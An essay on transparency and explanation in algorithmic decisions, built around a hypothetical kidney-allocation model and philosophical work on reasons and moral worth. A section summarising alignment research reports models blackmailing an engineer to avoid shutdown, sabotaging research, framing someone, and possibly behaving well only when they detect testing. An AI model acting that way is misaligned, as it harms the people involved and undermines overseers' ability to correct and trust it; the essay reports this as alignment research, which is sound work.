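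If people know so little about why they decide as they do, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. The argument runs as follows:

1. People often cannot report the actual basis of their decisions, and offer reasons afterwards that make the decisions look rational.
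2. We still accept such reasons from judges, doctors and officials, without asking for a full causal account.
3. Automated systems are no more opaque than people.
4. So it is a double standard to reject them because their reasons may not match what happened inside.

The first premise has good support as long as "often" isn't read as "always". Haiku's explanation of how it did its sum is no worse than a shopper's explanation of why she chose her stockings, so it is inconsistent to trust hers and ridicule Haiku's.

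But the second premise describes what we tolerate more than what we think is good enough. Where human confabulation does damage, institutions have stopped relying on people's accounts of their own reasons. Orchestras hold auditions behind screens, and examiners mark papers without names, because someone who sincerely reports judging only the work may be mistaken. A hospital takes the same approach to the model when it removes the word "young" from its messages and checks whether the recommendations change.

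Peters's reply, *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the third premise by arguing that people tend to regulate themselves to fit the reasons they give. Suppose a surgeon picked Patient A because she found her more likable, but told colleagues she did so because Patient A would gain more years of life. The next week, she has to choose between a charming patient who would gain few years and a rude one who would gain many. She may well choose the rude one because she has publicly committed herself to choosing by years gained, in which case her false explanation of the first decision helped to produce the second.

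Research on choice blindness supports this. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed people's answers about political issues and asked some of them to give arguments for the reversed answers. A week later, people's opinions had shifted toward the reversed answers, considerably more so among those who had given arguments. Even invented reasons can therefore change what people think. The finding is also a problem for Peters, because these people were regulating themselves to fit an opinion they had never held. Consistency makes someone easier to predict, which is useful, but it does not make the original explanation true or the resulting conduct good, and the surgeon's later scruples do not help Patient B, whose case came first.

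The reply works best against systems that explain a decision from outside, such as a program that highlights the inputs that most affected a credit score. The highlighting has no effect on the next score. Peters adds that these explanations may mislead people, who are used to others being bound by the reasons they give. An applicant who reads that a short credit history lowered her score may assume that the lender will treat credit history consistently.

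Language models are a less clear case, because their explanations become part of the text they process next. If a model has written "she will gain more years", that sentence could guide its next recommendation in the same conversation. To test this, one could give the model a first pair of patients and ask for its reason in only half of the runs. Every run would then continue with a second pair, in which the younger patient has *less* to gain. If the model chose the older patient more often in the runs where it had stated a reason, the reason would be regulating its conduct. The test also needs a group of runs in which someone else in the conversation makes a remark about years of life, since the words alone might have the same effect.

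Even if the model passed, its reason would be lost when the conversation ended unless the hospital stored it and supplied it again, whereas the surgeon's colleagues would remember her reason. But the hospital can restore the model to the state it was in when it chose Patient A, change the estimate of the patient's remaining years, and see whether the model chooses her again. Nobody can do this with the surgeon. We would be glad to have the same evidence about the surgeon, so asking for it about the model is not a double standard.

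## Whether a good justification makes the real reasons unnecessary

A hospital can investigate what caused its model's recommendations, but the work is slow and often inconclusive. Perhaps it should instead check only whether there are good reasons for each recommendation. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu defend a policy like this in *Justifiability and AI*, and one of their main examples is a waiting list for kidney transplants.

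### The case for justifiability

Their argument has these steps:

1. An explanation of a decision has to give the motivating reasons behind it.
2. Complex AI models are black boxes, and the usual tools for explaining them do not deliver motivating reasons.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which can be good ones whatever moved the decision-maker.
4. People can supply normative reasons for a model's decisions by ordinary moral argument.
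5. People can reasonably trust something without understanding how it works.
6. So they can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a model's prediction after the fact. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a much simpler model that also refuses him, but only by adding up weighted factors such as income and debt. Those weights become his explanation. Another applicant would get different weights, because each simple model approximates the bank's model only for cases close to that applicant's.

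SHAP divides a prediction among a model's inputs using a rule from game theory that can also split a bill. Suppose a taxi costs $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone and $20 for both. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she is counted first and $5 if she is counted second, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob adds $15 or $10, so his share is $12.50. These shares may be fair, but Alice could not learn from them how the taxi company sets its prices.

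This is a good argument against LIME and SHAP, but a weaker one against experiments that change a network's own activations, because those experiments test the network itself rather than a simpler substitute. Graff's dilemma leaves open whether the causes they find are motivating reasons, but the experiments can at least show that a proposed reason played no part in the decision.

*Justifiability and AI* separates justification from motive by comparing AI decisions with court rulings. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, simply favors the police, but her task is to review whether the reasons in the opinion are sound. Similarly, a patient called Tom who learns that he is low in the kidney queue should get a moral argument. It might compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected benefit with other patients'. People would have to make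 this argument, because the paper doubts that anyone should leave moral reasoning to a machine. The kidney model's sentence about years of life would therefore not be enough unless the hospital was prepared to defend it.

Not every decision has a good justification. In the paper's extreme case, 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health fill the top half of the queue, 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties fill the bottom half, and Tom is number 57. One might still defend the order by saying that a lottery produced it. A fair lottery would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, and, more importantly, the defense works only if there was a lottery. Likewise, a promise that race played no part works only if it is true. Some of the best justifications are claims about how the decision was made, so nobody can offer them without knowing something about the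 process.

The comparison with courts also has an exception, conceded in a footnote: evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. It would matter partly because bribery is corrupt, which a model's association with the word "young" is not. But a bribed judge would also have ruled the same way if the law had favored the other side, and a model that always follows its association with "young" has the same fault.

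The step about trust looks right as far as it goes. Doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials support its use and regulators approve it. The paper adds that understanding can even destroy trust. A simple, open and otherwise fair organ algorithm might cut a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, and anyone who understood it would trust it less. The example shows that understanding does not guarantee trust, but also why a hospital would want to understand the algorithm before using it, since the arguments for individual placements would probably never mention the cars.

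### Interpretability as a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a similar position with a different argument, which Pedeferri (2021) summarizes in *Against Interpretability*. She complains that people who demand interpretability seldom specify whether they want to understand the prediction, the workings that produced it or the justification for it. An account of the workings is not a justification, just as a description of someone's firing neurons would not answer the question of why she said what she said. Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and should be free to pursue those goals by any method that works.

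Krishnan seems right that interpretability is a means to other ends. But we can do without it only if other methods would catch the same failures, including cases where a system does the right thing for a bad reason. Whether they would is a practical question that Krishnan's argument leaves open.

The remark about neurons also conflates two things that a person might say instead of giving a justification. *Justifiability and AI* does the same in its example of a child who throws a rock at a window. A parent who asks why he did it wants to know why he thought it was acceptable, not how he bent down and moved his arm. The paper calls this a request for normative reasons, but what the child *thought* made it acceptable is his motivating reason. If the room turned out to be full of smoke, there was an excellent reason to break the window, but a parent who learned that the child had known nothing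 about the smoke would still want to reprimand him.

### Doing right for the wrong reason

Kant's best-known example of this is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. An inspector who asked only whether the prices were justifiable would find nothing wrong. Yet the shopkeeper does not deserve much praise for them. Philosophers say his action lacks moral worth, meaning roughly that it does not speak well of him.

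In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that people deserve praise for a right action only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper who is fair for the sake of profit seems to do right by accident, and not only because the pursuit of profit often leads people to cheat. If an invisible hand made sure that the profitable choice was always the right one, he would be completely reliable, but his fairness would still seem accidental, much as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel.

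A person can want to do the right thing, and do it, without acting for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He is right not to kill her, but not because she is Jewish.

A person also does not have to believe that she is doing right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he cannot, and concludes that he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he cannot do it largely because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, so he acts for the right reason without knowing it. Jonathan Bennett takes Huck to be merely soft-hearted, which would make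 his good deed a matter of luck. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* defends Kant by arguing that Huck does act from duty, because he is implicitly committed to the principle of respecting people's humanity.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits, 2010) holds that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. Others side with Kant. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes the dispute as being over whether a morally worthy action is one done *because* it is right or because of the features that make it right.

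Markovits's account classifies the possible causes of the kidney recommendation quite differently from the way an inspector of justifications would. If choosing Patient A is right because she would gain more years, a model that recommended her for that reason would meet the standard. A model that recommended her to gain examiners' approval would be in the shopkeeper's position. One that reacted to the word "young" would resemble Bennett's Huck, who hardly acts for a reason at all.

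A model that deferred to a guideline is harder to classify. Toppinen (2018), in *From duty for the right reasons*, discusses a similar case from Paulina Sliwa. Anna does not know whether to lend money to her alcoholic sister, and refuses because a friend with good judgment advises her to. Sliwa thinks Anna deserves praise even though she does not act on whatever makes refusing right. If so, an action can have moral worth even when the agent's reasons are not the ones that make it right, and following a good guideline might be respectable too.

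Huck also shows that an agent's stated reasons can be worse than the real ones. A model might write that it will not operate without a consent form because the rules forbid it, when it is actually refusing because the patient said no. Someone who judged the model by its written justifications would then underrate it.

### Whether moral worth matters for a machine

Moral worth concerns praise and blame, and it is unclear whether a model can deserve either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. If the kidney model has no such capacity, it is a mistake to criticize its choices for lacking moral worth. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that it is conceptually possible for an AI system to act on moral considerations across a very wide range of circumstances, though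 it accepts that current systems may fall short.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think the lack of right reasons matters even in a machine that is not an agent. One of their objections to autonomous weapons is that a weapon could choose the same targets as a good soldier but not for the right reasons, which would make its decisions deficient in at least that respect. This objection has some force where a machine replaces a person whose motives we valued, but less where people remain responsible. Surgeons who adopt a well-tested model because it will save more patients, for example, can themselves be acting for the right reasons.

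In any case, the hospital needs reliability, which is not the same as moral worth. Arpaly's invisible hand makes the shopkeeper reliable but not admirable. A person can also be admirable without being reliable. In a case that Toppinen takes from Markovits and Sliwa, a man risks his life to save a drowning stranger, but he would not have done so if his dog had been with him, because he would have refused to leave it. He deserves credit for the rescue, but he would be an unreliable lifeguard.

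So the hospital can leave praise and blame aside and still care about the model's reasons as evidence of what it will do next. The shopkeeper's customers have the same interest in his reasons, because he may stop charging fair prices if cheating becomes profitable. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write the Google DeepMind roadmap on moral competence, makes a related point in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026). The article quotes the roadmap's claim that moral competence, which means reaching acceptable answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale.

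### "Young" as a stand-in for years of life

Suppose the hospital has decided, after proper moral argument, that a kidney should go to whoever will gain more years from it, but its model always recommends the younger patient. The hospital tests the model on 1,000 pairs of patients. The younger patient would gain more years in 950 of them, so the model is wrong in the other 50, an error rate of 5%.

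A second hospital adopts the model. Many of its younger patients have other serious illnesses, so the younger patient has more to gain in only 700 of 1,000 pairs. The model has not changed, but its error rate is now 30%.

Every verdict at both hospitals was justified by saying that this patient will gain more years of life. Justifications like that are easy to produce. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses, they included 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models against a psychological scale of moral development and found that some gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices.

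Defenders of justifiability can answer that the 300 bad decisions were not justified, because the principle was fine but the sentence about Patient A was false. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an approach that evaluates a policy by whether its justification survives critical scrutiny. A critic who checked the survival figures would catch the error, but if someone has to work out who will gain more years for every pair of patients, the hospital has little need for the model.

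They can also reply that their thesis requires a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, and this one was not reliable at the second hospital. But the second hospital had to decide whether to trust the model before seeing its mistakes, and its only evidence was the first hospital's test. With 1,000 cases, that test estimates the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but only for patients like the ones tested. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem partly because it can undermine generalizability. If the second hospital had known that the model relied on age, it would have known what to expect when using the model on its own patients.

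### Whether wider testing is enough

In this example, wider testing would clearly have revealed what the first hospital's model was doing, without anyone looking inside it. The hospital could even have found the problem in its existing results, because the model had chosen the younger patient in all 50 of its mistakes. If the model had been estimating years of life with some random error, about half of the mistakes should have favored the older patient, and the chance of all 50 favoring the younger one would have been about one in a quadrillion. Another hundred pairs in which the older patient had more to gain would have confirmed this, because the model would have got every one wrong.

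The roadmap that May worked on recommends tests of this kind, which vary both relevant and irrelevant features. For example, whether a lie is wrong depends partly on whether it helps to plan a surprise party, but not on the day of the week someone tells it. The researchers also want to test the same scenarios in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list.

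But tests like these are still a way of finding out the model's reasons. When the hospital sorts the model's mistakes by age, it learns what the model responds to without looking inside it. The test's success supports the claim that nobody needs to open the black box, but it counts against the claim that a good justification makes the real basis of a decision unimportant.

Testing from outside also has limits. Somebody has to suspect the stand-in before they can test for it. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and the feature that matters may be one nobody listed, such as the layout of the hospital's form. Even if testers run all million cases, it is hard to know the right answers. A hospital can see how long the patient who got the kidney lives, but it never learns how long the other patient would have lived with it. The 300 mistakes might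 therefore go unnoticed for years.

The most serious limit is that a model that detects signs of testing may behave well in every extra case too. Evidence from inside the model could help, although natural language autoencoders are still far from reliable. A sensible hospital would use both kinds of evidence, starting with outside tests because they are cheaper.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has compared training a model on right actions with training it on the reasons for them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways, then ran three tests that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The table shows how often the models did so, averaged over the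 tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in cases like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of case, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with discussion | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

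The drop from 15% to 3% is striking because Claude does the right thing in every example in both sets. The researchers produced the better set by telling the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, then deleted these instructions before training. The results were similar when they used 8,000 examples from each set.

The advice examples resemble the tests less, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit and explains how to make the decision well. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. To prepare the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

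The training sets also differed in how well their effects carried over to other situations. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the experimental models in an older version of such an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Test-like training seems to have taught something that goes with good conduct in the tests but not elsewhere, just as youth went with years of life in some cases but not others. Kutasov and colleagues discovered this by testing more widely, which counts in favor of that method.

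They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations alone. The model's own reasons may also have changed, though this is a stronger claim. The best evidence for it is the transfer from advice to action. A question about a power grid has little in common with an engineer's affair except considerations such as honesty and respect for human oversight, so a model that had learned only surface features should not have improved so much.

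The models' written reasoning supports this. In one response before the training, the model acknowledged that using the affair could be considered blackmail, but called this an ethical gray area and went ahead because the stakes were high. So it could already state the objection. In a response to the same test after training on advice, the model rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy. If these responses are a fair guide, the training made the model act on a normative reason it had previously set aside, rather than giving it a new one.

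However, the "reasoning" in the training examples was the explanation Claude gives to users, and the researchers had turned off extended thinking. The model may have learned to write ethical explanations, which then steered its actions because they became part of the text it was continuing. The reasons would then have a real but shallow effect on conduct, which should disappear if the model had to act without writing anything first.

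The training may instead have strengthened a character. Claude misbehaved much more when the story gave the AI a different name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model takes such a test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaves like an AI in fiction. In other experiments, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. A model might refuse because that is how its character behaves, without regard for the person it would have blackmailed. But if it kept up the character in every situation and responded to everything the character would care about, it would be hard to say what was missing.

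Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and their comparison cannot show which of these possibilities is correct. A first test would be to train another copy of the model on the same refusals with the shopkeeper's kind of reason attached, such as that blackmail usually comes to light and gets AI systems shut down. If misbehavior fell just as far, the ethical content of the original explanations would not explain the drop. Researchers could then put both copies in a situation where the engineer would give in and nobody could find out. Either copy should send the threat if it had adopted the shopkeeper's reason, but not if it had learned to care about what blackmail does to people.

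## What counts as an adequate explanation, and for whom

Suppose the hospital's researchers have studied the model and everything went well. They know that it estimated how many years of life each patient would gain from the kidney, about 20 for Patient A and 9 for Patient B, and recommended the patient with the larger number. They also know that it favors whichever patient the message mentions first, here Patient A, by the equivalent of about one year. Patient B now asks why he did not get the kidney. The hospital could give him any of these accounts, and all of them are true:

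- *A circuit diagram.* Neurons in layer 14 compute a number for each patient from age and health. Layer 20 subtracts one number from the other, and layer 26 turns a positive difference into the words "Patient A".
- *A list of weighted factors.* Age contributed 92% of the margin in Patient A's favor and order of mention 8%. Waiting time and medical match contributed nothing.
- *A counterfactual.* The model would have recommended Patient B if he had been 29 or younger, or if Patient A had had an illness that left her fewer than eight years to gain.
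- *A statement of reasons.* The model recommended Patient A because she would gain more years of life, which is what it was trying to achieve.

Whether any of these is adequate depends on what an explanation has to do, and partly on who is asking.

### Faithfulness and what would have changed the decision

An account that gets the process wrong does not explain the decision, however convincing it sounds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation needs an independent check that could refute it. It cites Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods give the same output after a network's weights are randomized. Such methods explain nothing about the network. Researchers can independently check the statement of reasons, because it implies that the model will switch to Patient B if they reverse its estimates.

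*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) sets a lower standard. It argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of activations. On this view, a model's justification is correct if it fits the structure of the subject. This works for arithmetic, where carrying the 1 justifies Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum even though the model never carried anything. But Patient B is asking about a choice. "She will gain more years" would fit the facts about kidneys even if the model had only reacted to the word "young", so he can't use the lower standard to determine whether the model chose for the stated reason or just reacted to the word.

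An explanation can be faithful without being complete. The statement of reasons omits the advantage of coming first, but this is harmless here because Patient A was ahead by 11 years without it. If the two estimates had been half a year apart, the order would have decided the outcome, and the same omission would have made the statement false.

Another popular condition is that an explanation should include what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed explaining automated decisions this way. The ideal counterfactual describes the smallest change to the real situation that would have produced a different result.

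Taken literally, the condition is too strong. Suppose a second program would have replaced any recommendation of Patient B with one of Patient A, but never had to. No change to the estimates would have changed what the hospital received, yet the estimates still explain it. The condition also excludes useful "even if" explanations, or semi-factuals. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gives the example of someone who would have been refused a loan even if they had asked for much less. Similarly, the hospital could tell Patient B that the model would have chosen Patient A even if Patient B had been ten years younger. This tells him that the decision was not close, although it names no change that would have helped him.

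It could also mislead him. People often use semi-factuals to persuade others that a feature matters less than it seemed, so Patient B might conclude that his age hardly counted. Counterfactuals carry a similar risk. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank who is refused a loan. Suppose the bank truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of $55,000. She will naturally assume that $60,000 would also have been enough, but in a complex model it might not be.

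A more plausible condition is that an explanation should help someone work out which differences matter. Researchers can measure this. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation, and any improvement is due to the explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that models' explanations helped people predict the models' summaries of news stories, but left a lot of room for improvement with medical suggestions.

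Prediction can't replace faithfulness, though. "It picks the younger patient" would correctly predict most of this model's choices and still be the wrong explanation.

### What the asker understands and already believes

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, distinguish explanation from understanding, so on their view the circuit diagram can be an explanation even though Patient B can't follow it. They go through four philosophical accounts of explanation and argue that, on all of them, making an explanation more complicated does not stop it from being one. For example, if a result follows from a law of nature, it still follows after someone replaces that law with fifty smaller ones that jointly imply it. Understanding also depends on the person, so an explanation that is clear to a network's engineer may not be clear to a radiologist.

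Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one. In one of their examples, an explanation of how a network classifies breast tissue contains a variable *v*. Someone investigates how the system was set up, learns that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on a scan, and replaces *v* with those words throughout. They also describe *local* interpretations, which cover only a narrow range of cases, and *approximate* ones.

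The hospital's accounts form a chain of this kind. Restricting the circuit diagram to one pair of patients and replacing "the number from layer 14" with "expected years of life gained" turns it into something close to the statement of reasons. But nobody designed layer 14, so the researchers had no set-up to consult and had to establish what the number stands for by radical interpretation. If they got it wrong, the clearer explanation is false even though the diagram is correct. Interpretation in this sense is therefore safe only when someone can justify the substitution.

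Philosophers who favor *pragmatic* accounts of explanation object that an explanation has to suit its audience. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that a why-question usually assumes a set of alternatives, and that these can depend on the asker's interests. Patient B wants to know why the model chose Patient A *rather than him*. An engineer may want to know why it chose anyone instead of first asking for more test results, as it usually does. Erasmus and colleagues can accept all this but treat it as a condition on good explanations, rather than on explanations in general. On either view, the hospital has to give Patient B an answer he can follow.

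A faithful and clear answer won't help Patient B if it only repeats what he already knows, such as that the other patient is younger. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanation, but argue that a definition must also account for how far the listener already believes each fact that an explanation could offer. They use their definition to examine why language model outputs are so difficult to explain well.

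Formal work on causation reaches a similar position. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines explanation relative to the asker's knowledge, which it represents as the set of situations she considers possible. A fact can explain an outcome for her only if the two occur together in at least one of these situations. The definition also excludes facts she is already sure of.

Suppose Patient B thinks there is a 60% chance that the model simply favors the young, a 30% chance that it compares years of life, and a 10% chance that it gives whatever answer examiners seem likely to approve. Being told "She is younger" does not change these figures. The second half of the counterfactual, about an illness that leaves Patient A few years to gain, rules out a simple preference for youth. The other two possibilities both predict the switch, so the chance that the model compares years of life rises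 to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. To rule out the possibility that the model gives answers examiners would approve, he would need to hear about a different experiment. Patient A, who never suspected a preference for youth, would learn much less from the same counterfactual, so it is hard to write one explanation for everyone.

But an explanation can just connect facts a person already knows. Patient B might know both life expectancies and know that the hospital wants to save years of life, but never have put these together. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) holds that a person needs an explanation when her beliefs did not lead her to expect the result. Someone who expected it may still want to know whether she was right about the reasons, but the paper treats that as a different question. That seems too strict. A patient who expected to lose because of his age, and learns that he lost because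 of his heart, has surely had something explained to him.

### Reasons, and grounds for complaint

Some explanations are complete without citing anything the model treated as a reason for its choice. If an engineer asks why the model changed its recommendation when she swapped the order of the patients, the answer is that it favors whichever patient is listed first. Nothing suggests that the model treats being listed first as a merit, so inventing a reason would make the explanation worse.

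Patient B, by contrast, wants to know what consideration against him or in favor of her led to the model's choice. An adequate answer must name that consideration if there was one. If a word association produced the choice, the hospital should tell him that no consideration did. That would be more useful to him than a respectable-sounding explanation about years of life.

An explanation doesn't always have to let people contest the decision either. Patient A may want to know why she was chosen without wanting to change anything, but for Patient B, being able to contest the decision matters a great deal. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that people can agree on all the facts and still dispute the reasoning behind a decision, but only if they know what led to it. Patient B might object that nine years is too low because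 the model used an old heart scan. Or he might accept the figure and argue that nobody should be denied a kidney for being 61. The statement of reasons lets him make both objections, but he also needs someone with the authority to act on them, which an explanation can't provide.

### The four accounts for four people

The same account can be excellent for one person and useless for another:

| Account | Engineer | Auditor | Patient B | Doctor who wants to learn |
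|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram | Best: shows which part to repair | Useful if tests could refute it | Useless | Nearly useless |
| Weighted factors | Reveals the effect of order, but not its source | Good across many cases | Easy to misread | Shows what mattered, but not why |
| Counterfactual | Good for checking a repair | Best: the auditor can rerun it | Good: suggests which facts to check | Good practice material |
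| Statement of reasons | Too coarse | A claim to test | Best: gives him something to dispute | A start |

The list of weighted factors is a poor explanation for Patient B. "Age: 92%" sounds like prejudice against older people, when age mattered only because it affected the estimate of years gained. The list would look the same if the model *were* prejudiced, so it leaves him with a grievance and no way to tell whether it is justified. An auditor could settle this by checking the lists for pairs in which the younger patient is very ill.

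The auditor shouldn't accept the statement of reasons on trust, because a hospital with something to hide would choose the same wording. But without the statement, the auditor might not know which counterfactuals to test. The accounts work better together, and an adequate explanation for Patient B may be a statement of reasons that an auditor has already tried to refute.

### Why being told the right answer is not enough

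The doctor wants to become better at deciding such cases. Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), distinguishes knowing that something is right or wrong from understanding why. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why.

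Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the moral conclusion from the reasons for herself, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons are a little different. Even being told the reason does not guarantee these abilities. If Eleanor's friend added that animals suffer, Eleanor could repeat this correctly and still be unable to say whether it applies to oysters.

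The doctor is in Eleanor's position if she reads only "Patient A". The added reason "because she would gain more years" is enough for the doctor to decide between a sick 30-year-old who would gain 6 years and a healthy 58-year-old who would gain 10. It is not enough if one patient would gain 12 years but has already lost a donated kidney by not taking his medication, and another would gain 10 and has waited twice as long. The doctor would then have to know why years of life matter and what else matters in the same way. Counterfactuals would help if the hospital gave her dozens of them, because she could try to predict each result and work out where she went wrong.

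The prediction test for explanations measures whether someone can tell what the model will do, but moral understanding requires working out what ought to be done. A doctor could learn from this training to predict the model perfectly, including the advantage it gives whoever comes first, and still understand nothing about fairness. So the researchers should also ask her to judge cases the model gets wrong, and see whether she notices the errors.

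Some philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa, doubt that relying on moral advice is any worse than relying on other advice. In Sliwa's example, Anna refuses her sister a loan on a friend's advice. Sliwa is right that deferring can be the best thing to do, especially for someone who knows that her own judgment is biased. Hills can accept this, because she thinks understanding matters for other reasons, including that it lets people justify themselves to others. If Patient B asks the doctor why he didn't get the kidney, she could answer that the model is usually right. That may be a good reason for her to have trusted it, but it does not tell him which facts about his case were decisive.

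*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) separates the ethical value of explanations from their value to people who want to learn, such as a doctor who wants to get better at diagnosing a disease. The two are harder to separate in moral decisions, because a doctor who understands why a model gave a kidney to one patient can also notice when its reasoning is unfair to the next.

### What the hospital owes Patient B

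Perhaps Patient B has a claim to an explanation whether or not it would make anyone's decisions better. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in "What We Owe to Decision-Subjects" (2023) that decision-makers have *duties of consideration* toward the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern what the decision-maker finds out and others concern how she acts on it. For the kidney, the argument runs roughly as follows:

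1. The hospital owes it to Patient B to find out what bears on his claim, and to decide on that basis.
2. If it follows a recommendation without knowing what produced it, it cannot tell whether the things that bear on his claim had anything to do with it.
3. So following an opaque model can wrong Patient B, even if the recommendation is correct.

The argument explains why people feel wronged by a decision nobody looked at, even when it is in their favor. It also applies if Patient B never asks for an explanation, because the duty concerns how the hospital decides.

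Coin tosses are a problem for the view that patients are owed consideration. Patient B thinks a fair hospital would have tossed a coin, but a coin toss involves no consideration of either patient. A defender can answer that the hospital considers the patients beforehand, when it judges their claims to be equal. But then a hospital could also do this beforehand by testing a model thoroughly and adopting it because its decisions depend on the right factors. This reply seems fair for ordinary cases. It is weaker for a patient with an unusual condition that the tests never covered, and the hospital may not know which patients have such conditions.

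Other defenders of explanation appeal to its use to the person affected by the decision. Buijsman describes Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations for informed self-advocacy. Patient B could use one to improve his chances of getting the next kidney, perhaps by having a new heart scan, and to hold the hospital to account for its decision about this one. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over people must explain themselves for that power to be legitimate, even when the results are as good as possible.

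Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg disagree that this establishes a general right to an explanation. According to a summary in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, "No Right to an Explanation" accepts that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Each might be true of Patient B. If a panel of doctors would decide his case afresh on request, he might not need to know what the model did. If nobody can say faithfully why a large model chose as it did, a right to an explanation is useless, or worse, encourages people to make one up. And if his real complaint is that the hospital counts years of life at all, he needs a say in its policy, which an explanation of one decision won't give him.

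These are good reasons against a right to an explanation of every automated decision, but they don't rule out narrower rights. A panel can only correct the mistakes it knows to look for, and Patient B can help it find one if he knows that the model used an old scan. And if the hospital can't feasibly explain a decision this important, that may be a reason to stop using the model rather than to deny patients an explanation.

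Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it, so any decision that requires one should not go to an opaque system. He also argues that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The catch doesn't apply to the kidney example. A hospital can be certain that years of life gained is an acceptable consideration without having a formula for estimating them from a scan, a blood test and a page of notes. Robbins could correctly reply that the estimate must also rest on acceptable considerations, and not, for example, on skin color. But it is easier to recognize an unacceptable consideration in an explanation than to list all the acceptable ones in advance.

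### Whether accuracy is enough

London (2019) and Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a sufficiently reliable medical system needs no explanation, because patient outcomes are what matter. Buijsman replies that reliability is not enough even by that standard. Patients are affected by the final decision, which a person usually makes after seeing the system's output, and people are bad at knowing when to follow it.

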